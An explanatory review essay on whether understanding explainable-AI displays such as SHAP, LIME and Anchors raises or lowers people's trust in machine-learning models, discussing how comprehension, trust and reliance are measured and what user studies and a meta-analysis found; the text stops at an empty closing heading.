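# Does understanding a model's explanation make people trust it, and do the findings hold beyond the tools studied?

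## Explanations, comprehension and trust

An explanation tool is software that shows why a machine-learning model gave a particular output. Banks, hospitals and employers use models whose workings even experts struggle to follow, and the research field that tries to make such models understandable is called explainable AI, or XAI. Researchers in the field often justify their tools by claiming that users who understand a model will trust it. User studies have not settled whether this is true. In *Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?*, Kaufman, Endres and colleagues (2025) describe the earlier findings as mixed. In their own study, the better participants understood a biased loan model, the less they trusted it.

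### One loan decision, five displays

A hypothetical loan applicant is 29, has some college education and works 40 hours a week in sales. A model uses five inputs (age, education, occupation, weekly hours and sex), puts her chance of approval at 0.30 and rejects her application. Five widely used explanation tools would each show something different about this rejection.

SHAP (Lundberg and Lee, 2017, *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*) starts from the model's average output and shows how much each feature adds or subtracts. If the average is 0.40, the display might show education adding 0.10 and hours adding 0.05, while occupation subtracts 0.02, age 0.08 and sex 0.15, giving an output of 0.30. LIME (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016, *Why Should I Trust You?*) generates many slightly altered versions of the applicant, records the model's output for each, and fits a simple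 weighted sum that approximates the model for cases like hers. The user sees a bar for each feature, pointing towards approval or refusal, next to the probabilities of the two outcomes.

ELI5 prints a table with green rows for features that helped our applicant and red rows for those that hurt. For models built from decision trees, ELI5's documentation defines a feature's contribution as the change in score at each step down the tree where that feature decides the branch. Ceteris-Paribus profiles ("other things equal") give every feature its own small plot. Biecek and Burzykowski's chapter *Ceteris-paribus Profiles* explains that a curve or a set of bars traces how the output would change if that one feature changed and the rest stayed fixed. The applicant's plot for sex might show 0.30 for "female" and 0.52 for "male". Anchors, described in Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin's *Anchors* (2018),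 gives an if-then rule that nearly always fixes the outcome, such as "if the applicant is female and works 40 hours or fewer, the outcome is refusal". One rule they extracted from a model of real lending data was that a credit score of 649 or below means a bad loan, whatever else is in the file.

The SHAP display shows how much sex counted against the applicant. With Ceteris-Paribus profiles, the reader has to work this out from the plots, and the Anchors rule gives no amount. Each of the five displays also explains only a single decision. Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026) criticize LIME and SHAP for this limitation in *Justifiability and AI*. They argue that a straight line that touches a curve at one point cannot follow it everywhere, so the weights that explain one applicant's refusal will differ from those for the next.

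### Comprehension, felt and tested

Comprehension is what users can show they know about a model's behaviour, scored against correct answers. The Anchors paper treats it as the ability to predict what the model will do with a case the user has not seen. Someone who is regularly confident in wrong predictions does not understand the model, however clear the explanation seemed. In one of the paper's examples, a model rates the film review "This movie is not bad", and LIME marks the word "not" as pushing towards a positive rating. A reader who assumes that "not" has the same effect in "not good" will mispredict the model's rating.

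Perceived comprehension is how well users say they understand, which can differ from how well they do when tested. Kaufman and colleagues measured both and found a correlation of r = 0.33.

The correlation r measures how closely two quantities follow a straight line, on a scale from −1 to 1. Suppose five people score 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 on a comprehension test and rate their trust in the model at 4, 5, 2, 3 and 1. Trust mostly falls as comprehension rises, and r is −0.8. If the ratings were 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1, r would be −1. Squaring r gives the share of the variation in one quantity that goes with variation in the other. The correlation between people's self-reported understanding and their test scores is weak, since an r of 0.33 means that self-reports account for about 11% of the variation in scores.

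The standardised difference d is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation within the groups. If people who saw one display rate their trust at 52 on average, people who saw another rate it at 47, and the standard deviation within each group is 10, then d is 5 divided by 10, or 0.5. If the ratings follow a bell curve, about 69% of the more trusting group would rate their trust above the other group's average. Researchers conventionally call a d of 0.2 small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large.

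### Trust, reliance and calibration

Trust is a user's stated belief that a model is accurate and fit to rely on. Reliance is whether the user acts on the model's output, whatever they say about it. Researchers still take this distinction from *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review of how people deal with automatic systems. Lee and See define trust as the attitude that an agent will help a person reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person has something to lose. For example, a loan officer who accepts a model's score risks a default, and the applicant risks an undeserved refusal. In their account, beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour, but many things can interfere along the way, so an operator may trust a system but not have time to switch it on.

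People can also rely on AI without trusting it. Students interviewed for *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026) called AI bad at mathematics but still used it because nobody else was available at two in the morning. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) cite recent evidence that trust ratings do not show whether people rely on AI appropriately, which means following its advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. The distinction between trust and reliance is not entirely clear in practice, though. Kaufman and colleagues define trust as perceived accuracy combined with willingness to rely on the model, and that willingness is close to what Lee and See would call an intention.

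Trust is calibrated when it is high where the model deserves it and low where it does not. Lee and See open with failures of both kinds. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty did not step in when the navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. Paper-mill operators rejected automated controllers that could have helped them. An average rating cannot show whether trust is calibrated. If one group rates both a good model and a bad one 4 on a six-point scale, and another rates the good one 6 and the bad one 2, their average trust is identical, but only the second group has distinguished between the models. *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (2026) observes that much empirical work still records trust as a single overall self-rating. Meanwhile, according to *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (2026), researchers now argue that the goal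 should be appropriate reliance or warranted trust rather than as much trust as possible.

### Four ways to get a correlation

Comprehension causes trust, or distrust, if changing only what a person knows about how a model behaves, while keeping the model and the stakes the same, would change how much she trusts it. This effect can be indirect. If better comprehension leads her to notice that the model penalizes women, and this lowers her trust, comprehension is still the cause. Her view of the model's fairness is a mediator, a variable through which the effect runs.

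A correlation between comprehension and trust is compatible with this and with three other arrangements.

Trust might change how much people feel they understand. Someone who already trusts the bank may find its display clear, while a suspicious customer may feel the same display leaves things out. This is a logical possibility, not a documented finding, and it is mainly a problem for self-ratings of understanding. Trust seems less likely to improve scores on factual questions, though a trusting reader might study the display less closely and score worse.

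A third factor, or confounder, might drive both comprehension and trust. *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues, 2020) gives an example from a related question. Well-funded projects tend to have both polished interfaces and accurate models, so polish and accuracy are correlated although neither causes the other. In the loan study, participants trusted the model more when they expected it to lend to them and, by a smaller margin, when they expected a refusal and agreed with it. These expectations would be a confounder if they also affected comprehension, for instance if people who expect a loan read the explanation less carefully.

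Finally, the explanation might affect comprehension and trust separately. A tidier chart could teach people more about the model and, independently, make the model look more professional. Kaufman and colleagues found that one redesign of their display shifted trust while comprehension barely changed, so at least some of a display's effect on trust doesn't depend on comprehension. The display is then a confounder too, and one that is especially difficult for experiments to handle. Assigning displays at random evens out the groups' expectations, education and opinions of banks, but it can't separate what people learned from the display from its other effects on them, because researchers can't assign comprehension itself at random.

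### Three positions on understanding and trust

The oldest position in the field is that understanding builds trust. The LIME paper assumes that people will not use a model they do not trust, and holds that trust depends directly on how well they understand the model's behaviour. In its example, software predicts that a patient has flu and shows the doctor that sneezing and headache counted for the diagnosis and the absence of fatigue against it. The doctor can then compare those reasons with medical knowledge and decide whether to accept the prediction. Lundberg and Lee assert in the second sentence of their introduction, with no citation, that correct interpretation of a model's output "engenders appropriate user trust". The view persists in *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025), where Paterakis, Castellani and colleagues write that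 opacity undermines trust and holds back adoption, and that a bare "yes" or "no" on whether a transaction is fraudulent is not enough.

Babic and colleagues argue that people can trust something without understanding it. People have trusted paracetamol for decades, though science still lacks a full account of how it relieves pain. That trust rests on institutions, including clinical trials, hospitals, their own doctor, and a regulator they believe cares about patients' safety. A model could earn trust the same way if it is reliable and its decisions are morally justifiable. Babic and colleagues add that understanding is not enough for trust either. For example, a simple, fully transparent algorithm might rank patients for donated organs on sensible grounds, except that it cuts a patient's chances by a tenth for driving a red sports car. Anyone who understood that rule would trust the algorithm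 less.

The paracetamol argument shows that trust does not *require* understanding. It does not settle whether understanding affects trust when people do have it, and the sports car example suggests that the effect is large. This is compatible with Lee and See's view that trust guides reliance when a complete understanding is impractical.

A third view, set out most fully by Jacovi and colleagues, is that understanding should raise trust in good models and lower it in bad ones. They call trust warranted when the model's trustworthiness causes it, and propose testing for this by measuring users' trust, making the model better or worse, and measuring trust again. Trust based on an attractive interface would not change, and it counts as unwarranted even if the model is good. They say an explanation can help build warranted trust only if the user understands how the model actually reasons and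 that reasoning matches what the user already considers good reasoning. A layperson who doesn't know how a specialist task should be done therefore can't gain trust this way, even from the simplest model.

The LIME paper may contain the best-known example supporting this view, despite the paper's opening premise. A classifier that sorted newsgroup posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism" was right 94% of the time on held-out data. LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which come from message headers and have nothing to do with religion. "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those belonged to the atheism class. The explanation was useful because it undermined trust in the classifier.

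The three positions imply different results. If understanding builds trust, the two should rise together for any model. If trust rests on institutions, understanding may matter little to people who have other grounds for confidence. If understanding helps people tell good models from bad ones, it should correlate with more trust in good models and less trust in bad ones, so a study of a single unfair model should find a negative correlation. However, the third position is partly a claim about what ought to happen. In practice, people may miss an obvious flaw or distrust a sound model for a poor reason.

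### Why generalisation is a separate question

Kaufman and colleagues ask under one heading whether the relationships they observed are causal and whether they hold beyond existing tools. A positive answer to one question does not imply a positive answer to the other.

An experiment can show that an effect is causal without showing that it holds in other settings. Suppose an experiment assigns displays at random and finds that showing users the weight a biased loan model gives to sex lowers their trust in it. We could not conclude that the same display would lower trust in a fair model, where the weight shown would give users little to object to. If the effect differed between the two models, fairness would be a moderator, a variable that changes the size or direction of an effect. The user's expertise, the task and the tool could also be moderators.

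A correlation can also hold across many tools without being causal. If people who expect a loan both trust the model more and read its explanation less carefully, the same negative correlation between understanding and trust could appear with SHAP, LIME and future tools, even though teaching people more about the model would not change their trust. Repeating the survey with more tools would make the correlation look more robust without showing that understanding affects trust.

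Knowing why trust fell helps predict where it will fall again. If participants lost trust because they saw that sex counted against women, the drop should recur with any tool that makes this visible and disappear when the model ignores sex. Testing these predictions requires studies with other tools and models.

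## How comprehension and trust are measured

Whether participants in a study "understood" a model depends on what the researchers asked them. The easiest questions to ask are about the display in front of them. For each loan decision, Kaufman and colleagues asked whether the model would approve the loan, which feature had the most predictive power, and which factors pushed the model towards "yes" or "no". Such questions have clear answers and suit almost any tool, so researchers can score SHAP and Anchors on the same scale. However, a participant who finds the longest bar on a SHAP display and notes its direction will do well, but may still be unable to predict what the model would do with the next applicant.

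### Reading more into a display than it contains

A quiz about what a display shows also misses the false beliefs people take away from it. In *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, Xuan, Small and colleagues (2023) looked for such beliefs in 200 people, most of whom knew little or nothing about machine learning. Participants saw four kinds of explanation for models that predict the risk of a chronic disease: a bar chart of how important each feature is to the model overall, a map of how the prediction changes with two of the features, a counterfactual (the smallest change to a patient's data that would flip the prediction), and the model's full structure. The models were simple enough for the researchers to guarantee that every explanation was accurate, so they could attribute mistakes to the reader.

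For each explanation, participants judged two statements as true, false or impossible to infer. One was about information the explanation gave, and the other was impossible to infer because it was about something the explanation left out. For the bar chart, the second statement was that increasing a person's BMI and insulin would increase the predicted risk of diabetes. Participants could not infer this because the chart showed how much each feature mattered, but not in which direction.

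On questions about information the explanation gave, participants were right 85% of the time with the map, 68% with the bar chart, 53% with the counterfactual and 50% with the full structure. On questions about information it left out, they did best with the counterfactual, but their 39% score was little better than picking one of three answers at random. They did worse with the map and the bar chart, the two displays they had read most successfully. With the bar chart, participants who drew an inference it didn't support were also more confident than those who recognized that they couldn't draw one.

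Misreading an explanation can change how much a user trusts the model. Suppose a user of the loan model sees a long bar for sex in a chart of overall importance and concludes that the model penalizes women. The chart would look the same if the model favoured women, so her trust falls because of a belief the chart does not support. If researchers measured her comprehension with a quiz about the lengths of the bars, they would record that she understood more and trusted less.

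### Predicting the model and describing its rule

Forward simulation is a harder test, in which participants predict a model's outputs without seeing them. Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used it in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* to find out whether more accurate explanations help people understand a model better.

The 200 participants looked at jagged curves and predicted whether an AI would label each one A or B. Every curve was a random walk with one added feature, a peak for class A or a valley for class B, covering 15% of its length. The random part had peaks and valleys of about the same size, so participants could not tell by eye which one counted. A heatmap over the curve highlighted the region that supposedly decided the label. For each participant, the share of the highlighted region that overlapped with the true one was fixed at 100, 85, 70 or 55%. Participants practised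 on 20 curves with feedback and then predicted 20 more without it. The researchers applied the labelling rule themselves instead of using a real AI, so they knew exactly what a correct explanation was. The task was abstract enough that no prior knowledge could help.

| Correctness of the heatmap | Mean accuracy (guessing gives 50%) | Standard deviation, in points | Described the right rule |
|---|---|---|---|
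| 100% | 69.0% | 23.7 | 14 of 51 |
| 85% | 62.5% | 17.9 | 17 of 51 |
| 70% | 54.4% | 13.1 | 4 of 50 |
| 55% | 52.5% | 12.5 | 2 of 48 |

Participants' accuracy was clearly lower at 70% and 55% heatmap correctness than with fully correct heatmaps. It did not detectably change between 70% and 55%, and the researchers could rule out a further drop of 10 points, or two extra errors in 20. Accuracy had little room to fall further because the 70% group was already close to guessing. The comparison between 85% and 100% was inconclusive, with a confidence interval from a 14.8-point drop to a 1.7-point gain.

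With fully correct heatmaps, the average combines some participants who predicted very well with others who stayed near chance. At 70% and 55% correctness, nobody got more than three quarters of the predictions right. Worse explanations mainly reduced the number of people who learned to predict well. Because every group had a heatmap, the study cannot show whether the poor ones misled people or merely failed to help.

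Baer and colleagues also asked participants to describe the pattern the AI used. In the fully correct group, 23 people predicted at least 16 of the 20 labels correctly, but only 12 of them mentioned local peaks or valleys. Nine described a different pattern and two reported none. Some may have learned to use the heatmap without forming an accurate idea of the rule, and others may have known the rule but been unable to describe it. At 85% correctness, nine of the 17 people who described the rule correctly got fewer than 16 predictions right.

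Participants' descriptions of a model are a noisy measure of comprehension, and they understate how much people understand if those people express themselves poorly. But descriptions can reveal wrong theories that prediction scores miss. A participant in a loan study might correctly predict most refusals while believing that the model decides by occupation, when it decides by sex. If her trust depends on why she thinks the model refuses loans, her prediction score won't explain that trust.

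### The feeling of understanding

The easiest way to measure comprehension is to ask people how well they understand. In Baer and colleagues' study, 59% of people shown fully correct heatmaps agreed that they understood how the AI worked, compared with 40% of those whose heatmaps were 70% correct and 37% of those whose heatmaps were 55% correct. Hardly anyone in the 55% group could predict the AI's decisions. Self-ratings correlated with accuracy only when the explanations were fully correct (r = 0.28 to 0.43, depending on the question), and even then mainly among people who predicted well.

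People can feel they understand something better than they do. Rozenblit and Keil coined the term "illusion of explanatory depth" after finding that people lowered their estimate of how well they understood everyday devices and natural phenomena once they had to explain them. The illusion is weaker for facts, such as the names of capitals, and for procedures, such as baking, where complete knowledge is easier to define. One suggested cause is that people mistake being able to name a system's parts for knowing how the parts work together.

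*I Think I Get Your Point, AI!* (Chromik, Eiband and colleagues, 2021) tested whether SHAP produces the same illusion. Participants played private lenders on a crowd-lending site and saw a spreadsheet of 16 loan requests, each with a predicted risk of default. Coloured shading showed how much each entry raised or lowered the prediction. In the main online study, 107 people rated their understanding from 1 to 7 at five points. The average was 4.33 after they saw the predictions alone and 4.75 after they explored the SHAP values. It changed little after they wrote down how the model worked (4.61) and took a test (4.63), then fell to 3.64 when they saw their results. On average, they answered 2.66 of the eight test questions correctly, compared with 1.86 expected from guessing.

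A drop after a bad mark is weak evidence of an illusion, since almost anyone would lower their self-rating then. Better evidence comes from another 40 participants, who went through most of the same steps while a moderator watched and spent longer on them. Their average self-rating fell from 4.60 to 3.95 right after they wrote their explanation, before any test or feedback. So an experiment that raises people's ratings of their own understanding has not necessarily raised their comprehension.

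### Asking people whether they trust the model

Researchers in explainable AI mostly measure trust with questionnaires. Kaufman and colleagues asked participants whether they trusted the model to decide on loans for themselves and for other people, whether the model was accurate, whether they trusted its training data, and whether "computer models can be trusted to make human decisions". Participants could answer the last question before seeing the model, so it measures a general propensity to trust. In *Knowing About Knowing*, He, Kuiper and Gadiraju (2023) found that this propensity was only weakly correlated (0.22) with trust in the system people had used, and not significantly correlated with reliance on it.

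Even established questionnaires may not measure what their designers intended. *To Trust or Distrust AI* (Scharowski and Brühlmann, 2024) tested the trust questionnaire that AI researchers use most, which Jian, Bisantz and Drury published in 2000. The 1,485 participants had watched trustworthy and untrustworthy AI systems at work. Jian, Bisantz and Drury had treated trust as a single scale from low to high, but the participants' answers fitted two scales better, one for trust and one for distrust. If that is right, averaging all the answers could give the same score to someone with no opinion and someone who sees strong reasons both for and against relying on the system.

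Researchers often shorten or reword validated questionnaires. *Systematic Review of the Use and Modification* (2025) notes that changing a scale's components can easily invalidate it. A single question about trust is quicker but usually less reliable than several, according to the survey *Trust, distrust, and appropriate reliance in (X)AI* (2023).

### Watching what people do

Researchers can instead measure trust by whether people act on the model's output. The simplest measure is how often they follow its advice, but people can agree with a model without paying attention to it. In a pilot of a fact-checking task for *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Sun and colleagues, 2026), participants who had to judge claims true or false read the evidence and often ignored the AI. The researchers changed the choice to "use AI prediction" or "do more research", which made people judge the AI itself. In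 the main experiment, 208 participants used the prediction 73% of the time when it was correct and 36% of the time when it was wrong. Both figures are needed because someone who accepts every prediction also accepts all the correct ones.

A second method is to record people's own answers, show them the model's, and see whether they change their minds. Of the 22 studies of appropriate reliance that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 had participants decide in steps like this. When the answer is a number, researchers can calculate the weight of advice, which is how far people move towards the model's answer as a share of the distance between the two answers. A loan officer who puts the risk of default at 20%, sees the model's 60% and settles on 30% has moved 10 points out of 40, a weight of 0.25. Researchers have used this figure as an objective measure of trust, but *Trust and Reliance in XAI*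 (2022) argues that it measures reliance.

Changes of mind are informative only when the model disagrees with the person, and they also depend on how sure the person was at first. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025) had 283 participants predict whether students would drop out of university. When the AI disagreed with them, they switched answers 48% of the time if it was right and 34% if it was wrong. The longer they had spent on their first answer, the less likely they were to switch.

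The same study shows that people may change their answers with little understanding of the explanation. Spillner and colleagues hid an instruction in one explanation to check whether participants were reading, and 87% of those shown that explanation missed the instruction. The AI had agreed with everyone's first answer in that case, so they had little reason to read on. But text explanations made participants much more likely to change their answers, and among people with no experience of AI, this happened almost regardless of whether the AI was right. This group switched 77% of the time when it was right and 73% when it was wrong.

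When people delegate, they hand over the decision before seeing the model's answer. *The Influence of Trust, Self-Confidence and Task Difficulty on Automation Use* (Patton, 2023) distinguishes automation that is always present from automation that a person can turn on or off. Turning it on is a bigger commitment than accepting one suggestion, so it may be a better sign of trust. But people also delegate because they are busy, bored or unsure of themselves, and the decision to delegate doesn't show which reason applied.

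### How closely stated trust matches reliance

Trust ratings and behaviour do not agree closely, so it matters which one a study measures. *The relationship of trust and dependence* (Patton and Wickens, 2024) reviewed studies of automation and found that the average correlation between trusting a system and depending on it was quite low. Warren and colleagues found a correlation of 0.425 between trust ratings and use of the AI's predictions, so trust accounted for about 18% of the variation in use. Among the dermatologists in *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, trust explained only 5.8% of the variation in the weight they gave to an AI's advice. Those who trusted it more were better at accepting correct advice after an initial mistake of their own, but worse at sticking to a correct diagnosis when the AI was wrong.

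Stated trust and dependence can also respond differently to the same change. In *Calibrating Trust, Reliance and Dependence in Variable-Reliability Automation*, Holland, Perry and Neyedli (2024) gave people an aid for identifying colours. During the task, its reliability rose from 50% to 100% for one group and fell from 100% to 50% for the other. Participants' dependence on the aid followed its reliability, but their stated trust did not differ between the groups. A researcher who had used only the questionnaire would have concluded that people had not noticed the change.

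### How measurement distorts a correlation

Some people give high ratings to everything, which can make ratings of understanding and trust correlate even when the two are unrelated. Suppose four people rate their understanding of a model and their trust in it from 1 to 7, and their pairs of ratings are (3, 3), (3, 5), (5, 3) and (5, 5). The correlation is zero. If four more people hold the same opinions but habitually rate everything two points higher, their ratings are (5, 5), (5, 7), (7, 5) and (7, 7), and the correlation across all eight people is 0.5.

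A comprehension test avoids the problem, because ticking high numbers does not produce right answers. If the four generous raters get the same test scores as the first four, the correlation between test scores and trust ratings goes back to zero. The habit of rating high may have affected Baer and colleagues' data. Their five self-ratings, of things such as understanding, helpfulness and completeness, correlated with each other at 0.65 to 0.83, but with accuracy at no more than 0.24. Some of the agreement between ratings is probably genuine, since people who find an explanation helpful may well also find it complete. The habit can only push a correlation upwards, so it could create a positive link between felt understanding and trust or hide a negative one, but it could not create a negative one.

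Unreliable measures, by contrast, shrink correlations towards zero. A measure's reliability is the share of the variation in its scores that reflects real differences between people rather than guessing, inattention and luck. If the errors in two measures are unrelated, the observed correlation equals the true one multiplied by the square root of the product of their reliabilities. For example, a short comprehension quiz might have a reliability of 0.5 and a trust questionnaire 0.8. The square root of 0.5 × 0.8 is about 0.63, so a true correlation of −0.6 between comprehension and trust would appear as about −0.38. Comprehension would then seem to account for 14% of the variation in trust instead of 36%. For the same reason, felt and tested comprehension may be more closely related than the loan study's correlation of 0.33 suggests.

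Luck may partly explain why Baer and colleagues found that self-ratings tracked accuracy only with fully correct explanations. If everyone guessed on all 20 test curves, their scores would have a standard deviation of about 11 points. In the group with 55% correct heatmaps, the standard deviation was 12.5, so most of the differences between members were luck, which no self-rating could track. Luck is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because scores varied much more at 85% correctness, yet most of the self-ratings still had almost no correlation with them. However, with 51 people in that group, a modest correlation could easily have gone undetected.

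### Which measures to compare

The best measures for testing whether understanding a model affects trust in it are a scored comprehension test and a trust questionnaire about that model. The test should include cases the participant has not seen and, ideally, statements that the explanation does not support. Participants should rate their trust before they see their test scores, because Chromik and colleagues' results suggest that feedback changes how people feel about their understanding, and it could also change their trust.

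Comparing comprehension scores with behaviour can show whether people who understand a model use it better. For this, researchers need to count acceptance of right and wrong advice separately and measure comprehension independently of reliance. Kaufman and colleagues note that some studies measure comprehension by how often people decide correctly with a model's advice. That score depends on whether people follow the advice, so correlating it with reliance would partly compare reliance with itself.

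The evidence is weakest when people rate both their own understanding and their own trust. These ratings can show that people who feel well informed also report more trust, which may matter to a company that wants customters to accept its model. But the two ratings could correlate only because some people give higher ratings in general, and even a genuine correlation would concern how well people feel they understand the model. Measuring trust through behaviour avoids the first problem, but self-rated understanding still doesn't test whether people know how the model behaves.

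## What correlations have been found across studies

*Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?* (Atf and Lewis, 2025) is a meta-analysis that combines the results of 90 studies to test the assumption that explainable systems earn more trust. The average correlation between explainability and trust was r = 0.196 (95% confidence interval 0.174 to 0.218).

This is a small positive correlation. Explainability accounted for about 4% of the variation in trust (the square of the correlation). In an experiment where half the participants saw an explanation, a correlation of this size would correspond to a standardised difference of d = 0.4, meaning that about 66% of those who saw the explanation would trust the system more than the average person who didn't. Atf and Lewis call the correlation "moderate" in some places and "weak" in others. "Weak" fits better by the usual convention, in which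 0.1 is small and 0.3 is medium.

### The average and the next study

The confidence interval is narrow because pooling 90 studies gives a precise estimate of the average. It does not measure how much the studies differ from one another, which is captured by two other figures.

τ² (tau-squared) estimates the variance of the true correlations, meaning the ones the studies would have found with unlimited participants. It was 0.009, and its square root, 0.095, is the standard deviation of the true correlations. I² (I-squared), the share of the variation in the studies' results that comes from these real differences and not from chance, was 78%. Together, the two figures imply that chance alone would have given the results a standard deviation of about 0.05, as in studies with around 400 participants each, which is about half the actual standard deviation.

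If the true correlations follow a bell curve, 95% of them lie within 1.96 standard deviations of the average, or about 0.19 (1.96 × 0.095). The true correlation in a new study should therefore fall between roughly 0.01 and 0.38, a range more than eight times as wide as the confidence interval. A bank that made its loan model more explainable might find almost no link with trust, or one twice as strong as the average. If it tested only 100 customers, sampling error would widen the range of correlations it could expect to observe to about −0.07 to 0.46.

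On the same assumption, only about 2% of true correlations would be negative. Kaufman and colleagues found a correlation of −0.28 between comprehension and trust in their loan study, which is five standard deviations below the pooled average. Ordinary variation between studies is unlikely to explain a gap that large. It is more likely that they measured a different relationship, or the same one under unusual conditions.

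### Explainability is not comprehension

Atf and Lewis's figure links trust to explainability, not to what users understood. Baer and colleagues point out that seeing an explanation may make people trust an AI more even if they don't understand how it works.

We can infer very little about the correlation between comprehension and trust from the correlation between explainability and trust. Suppose explainability correlates with trust at 0.2 and with comprehension at 0.5. The correlation between comprehension and trust could still be anything from −0.75 to 0.95. In general, if one variable has correlations a and b with two others, the correlation between those two can be anywhere within √((1 − a²)(1 − b²)) of a × b. Here, that is 0.85 either side of 0.1. For example, an explanation might make a biased lender look open and professional to most customers, while the few who read it closely discover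 the bias. Explanations would then raise trust on average, even though trust was lowest among the customers who understood the model best.

The 90 studies also differed in design. An experiment that assigns explanations at random measures an explanation's whole effect on trust, including the effect of a tidy layout. A survey in which people rate how explainable a system is and how much they trust it measures the link between those two opinions. An average over both kinds is hard to interpret, and the mix may be one reason the results vary so much.

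### Two checks on the pooled figure

Atf and Lewis report two values of Z (the average divided by its standard error), 17.126 and 7.68. Their confidence interval implies a standard error of about 0.011 and so a Z of about 17, which matches the first value. With a Z of 7.68, the interval would run from about 0.15 to 0.25. Both values are far above 1.96, the usual threshold for statistical significance, so the discrepancy affects the precision of the average but not the conclusion that it is positive.

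Publication bias could matter more, because the pooled correlation will be too high if researchers leave studies that find no link unpublished. One check is a funnel plot, which plots each study's correlation against its precision. Without this bias, precise studies should cluster near the average, and imprecise ones should spread evenly on both sides. A gap among the imprecise studies on the low side would suggest that some low correlations are missing.

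Atf and Lewis's funnel plot was symmetrical, but this is limited evidence because judging symmetry by eye is unreliable and large real differences between studies can hide a gap. The plot also can't reveal a bias that affects large and small studies equally, as might happen if researchers asked several questions about trust and reported only those with positive results. *The Impact of AI on Learners’ Self-Efficacy*, a 2026 meta-analysis of 23 education studies, treats an even funnel plot as only "a preliminary indication". It also uses Egger's test, which checks whether less precise studies report systematically larger effects, and calculates how many unpublished studies it would take to cancel its result.

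### A survey that measured understanding

In *Cognitive transparency and trust calibration in explainable AI systems*, Rehman (2026) surveyed 342 AI users in South Korea in May and June 2026. Each chose one AI system they had used and rated, from 1 to 5, how explainable, transparent and accurate it was, how well they understood it, and how much they trusted and relied on it. They also rated how well their trust matched the system's performance. Rehman calls this trust calibration, but "perceived calibration" is more accurate because the study didn't compare people's trust with the system's actual performance.

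People who felt they understood their system better also trusted it more, with a correlation of 0.582. Explainability and trust correlated at 0.527, well above the range of 0.01 to 0.38 expected from the meta-analysis.

Rehman arranged the ratings in a chain from explainability to reliance and estimated a path coefficient for each link. A coefficient of 0.5 means people one standard deviation higher on the first variable tend to be half a standard deviation higher on the second. Where two or more variables lead to the same one, Rehman estimated each variable's coefficient while holding the other variables constant.

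| Link in the chain | Path coefficient |
|---|---|
| Explainability → understanding | 0.349 |
| Transparency → understanding | 0.297 |
| Understanding → trust | 0.388 |
| Perceived accuracy → trust | 0.492 |
| Trust → perceived calibration | 0.631 |
| Perceived calibration → reliance | 0.600 |

The correlation between understanding and trust is 0.582, but the coefficient from understanding to trust is 0.388 because it leaves out the part associated with perceived accuracy. People who felt they understood their system also tended to think it was accurate (r = 0.393), and people who thought it was accurate trusted it more (coefficient 0.492). Multiplying these two numbers gives 0.193, which is the difference between the correlation and the coefficient, apart from rounding. So about a third of the correlation between understanding and trust reflects their shared association with perceived accuracy.

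The link between explainability and reliance was much weaker, at 0.051, which is the product of the four coefficients along the chain (0.349 × 0.388 × 0.631 × 0.600). The link between explainability and understanding was stronger among people who rated their general knowledge of AI more highly. Its coefficient was 0.541 for those one standard deviation above average and 0.156 for those one standard deviation below.

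Rehman stresses that the survey was cross-sectional, measuring everything at one point in time, so trust may have come before felt understanding. Rehman also raises the possibility that trust and perceived calibration are strongly linked because people who trust a system feel sure that their trust is justified, even when it is excessive.

A habit of giving high ratings could also have inflated the correlations. The smallest correlation in the data was 0.123, between knowledge of AI and reliance. If the habit raised every correlation equally, and these two variables are not negatively related in reality, it accounts for at most about 0.12 of the 0.582 correlation between understanding and trust. People who like a system may also rate everything about it favourably. The smallest correlation between two ratings of the chosen system was 0.221, for explainability and reliance, so by the same reasoning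 liking would explain less than half of the correlation between understanding and trust. This estimate could be too low if liking affects opinions, such as whether a system is understandable or trustworthy, more than it affects people's reports of how much they rely on it.

The correlation in Rehman's survey could also come from differences between systems, even if understanding a particular system better had no effect on trust in it. Participants chose their own systems, and the survey did not record which ones. Someone who chose a film recommender that works well and is easy to follow might rate both understanding and trust highly, while someone who chose an erratic chatbot might rate both low. Differences between systems can't explain Kaufman and colleagues' result, because everyone in the loan study judged the same model.

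### Two studies from 2020

An earlier study, *User trust and understanding of explainable AI* (Branley-Bell, Whitworth and Coventry, 2020), showed each of 70 people three predictions of whether hospital patients had breast cancer. The predictions came from a decision tree, a logistic regression and a neural network, each shown with its own kind of diagram. Participants rated how much they trusted each diagnosis and how well they understood how the system had reached it. Trust differed significantly between the three displays, but understanding did not. The researchers concluded that their results "question the contribution of understanding towards user trust".

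The experiment shows that something other than felt understanding affected trust, but not that understanding was irrelevant. With 70 participants, it could have missed a modest difference in understanding between the displays. Comparing averages for the three displays also does not test whether the people who understood a given display better trusted it more.

Participants also tended to trust malignant results more than benign ones and, to a lesser degree, to say they understood them better. The diagnosis could therefore be a confounder that makes understanding and trust correlate positively across cases. The researchers could detect this bias because they varied the diagnosis independently of the display, so that half of the participants saw a malignant result from each model and half saw a benign one.

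In the same year, Diprose and colleagues reported a positive link between understanding and trust among physicians. They described a hypothetical machine-learning calculator that estimated a patient's risk of pulmonary embolism (a blocked artery in the lung) and recommended either discharge or an angiogram (a scan of the blood vessels). Physicians who understood the output and felt able to explain it to patients were more likely to say they would follow the recommendation, which the researchers took as a sign of trust.

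Hallowell, Badger and colleagues (2022), in *I don’t think people are ready to trust these algorithms*, object that a physician might follow a recommendation from a tool she distrusts, particularly in a hypothetical case with only a few permitted answers. They also criticize the scenario, which gave little clinical information so that physicians would have no reason to disagree with the calculator. Real diagnoses are rarely like this. The lack of detail also made a negative correlation unlikely, because a physician who understands a model's reasoning can reject it only if she knows something about the patient that the reasoning contradicts or leaves out.

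### Does the sign depend on the measure?

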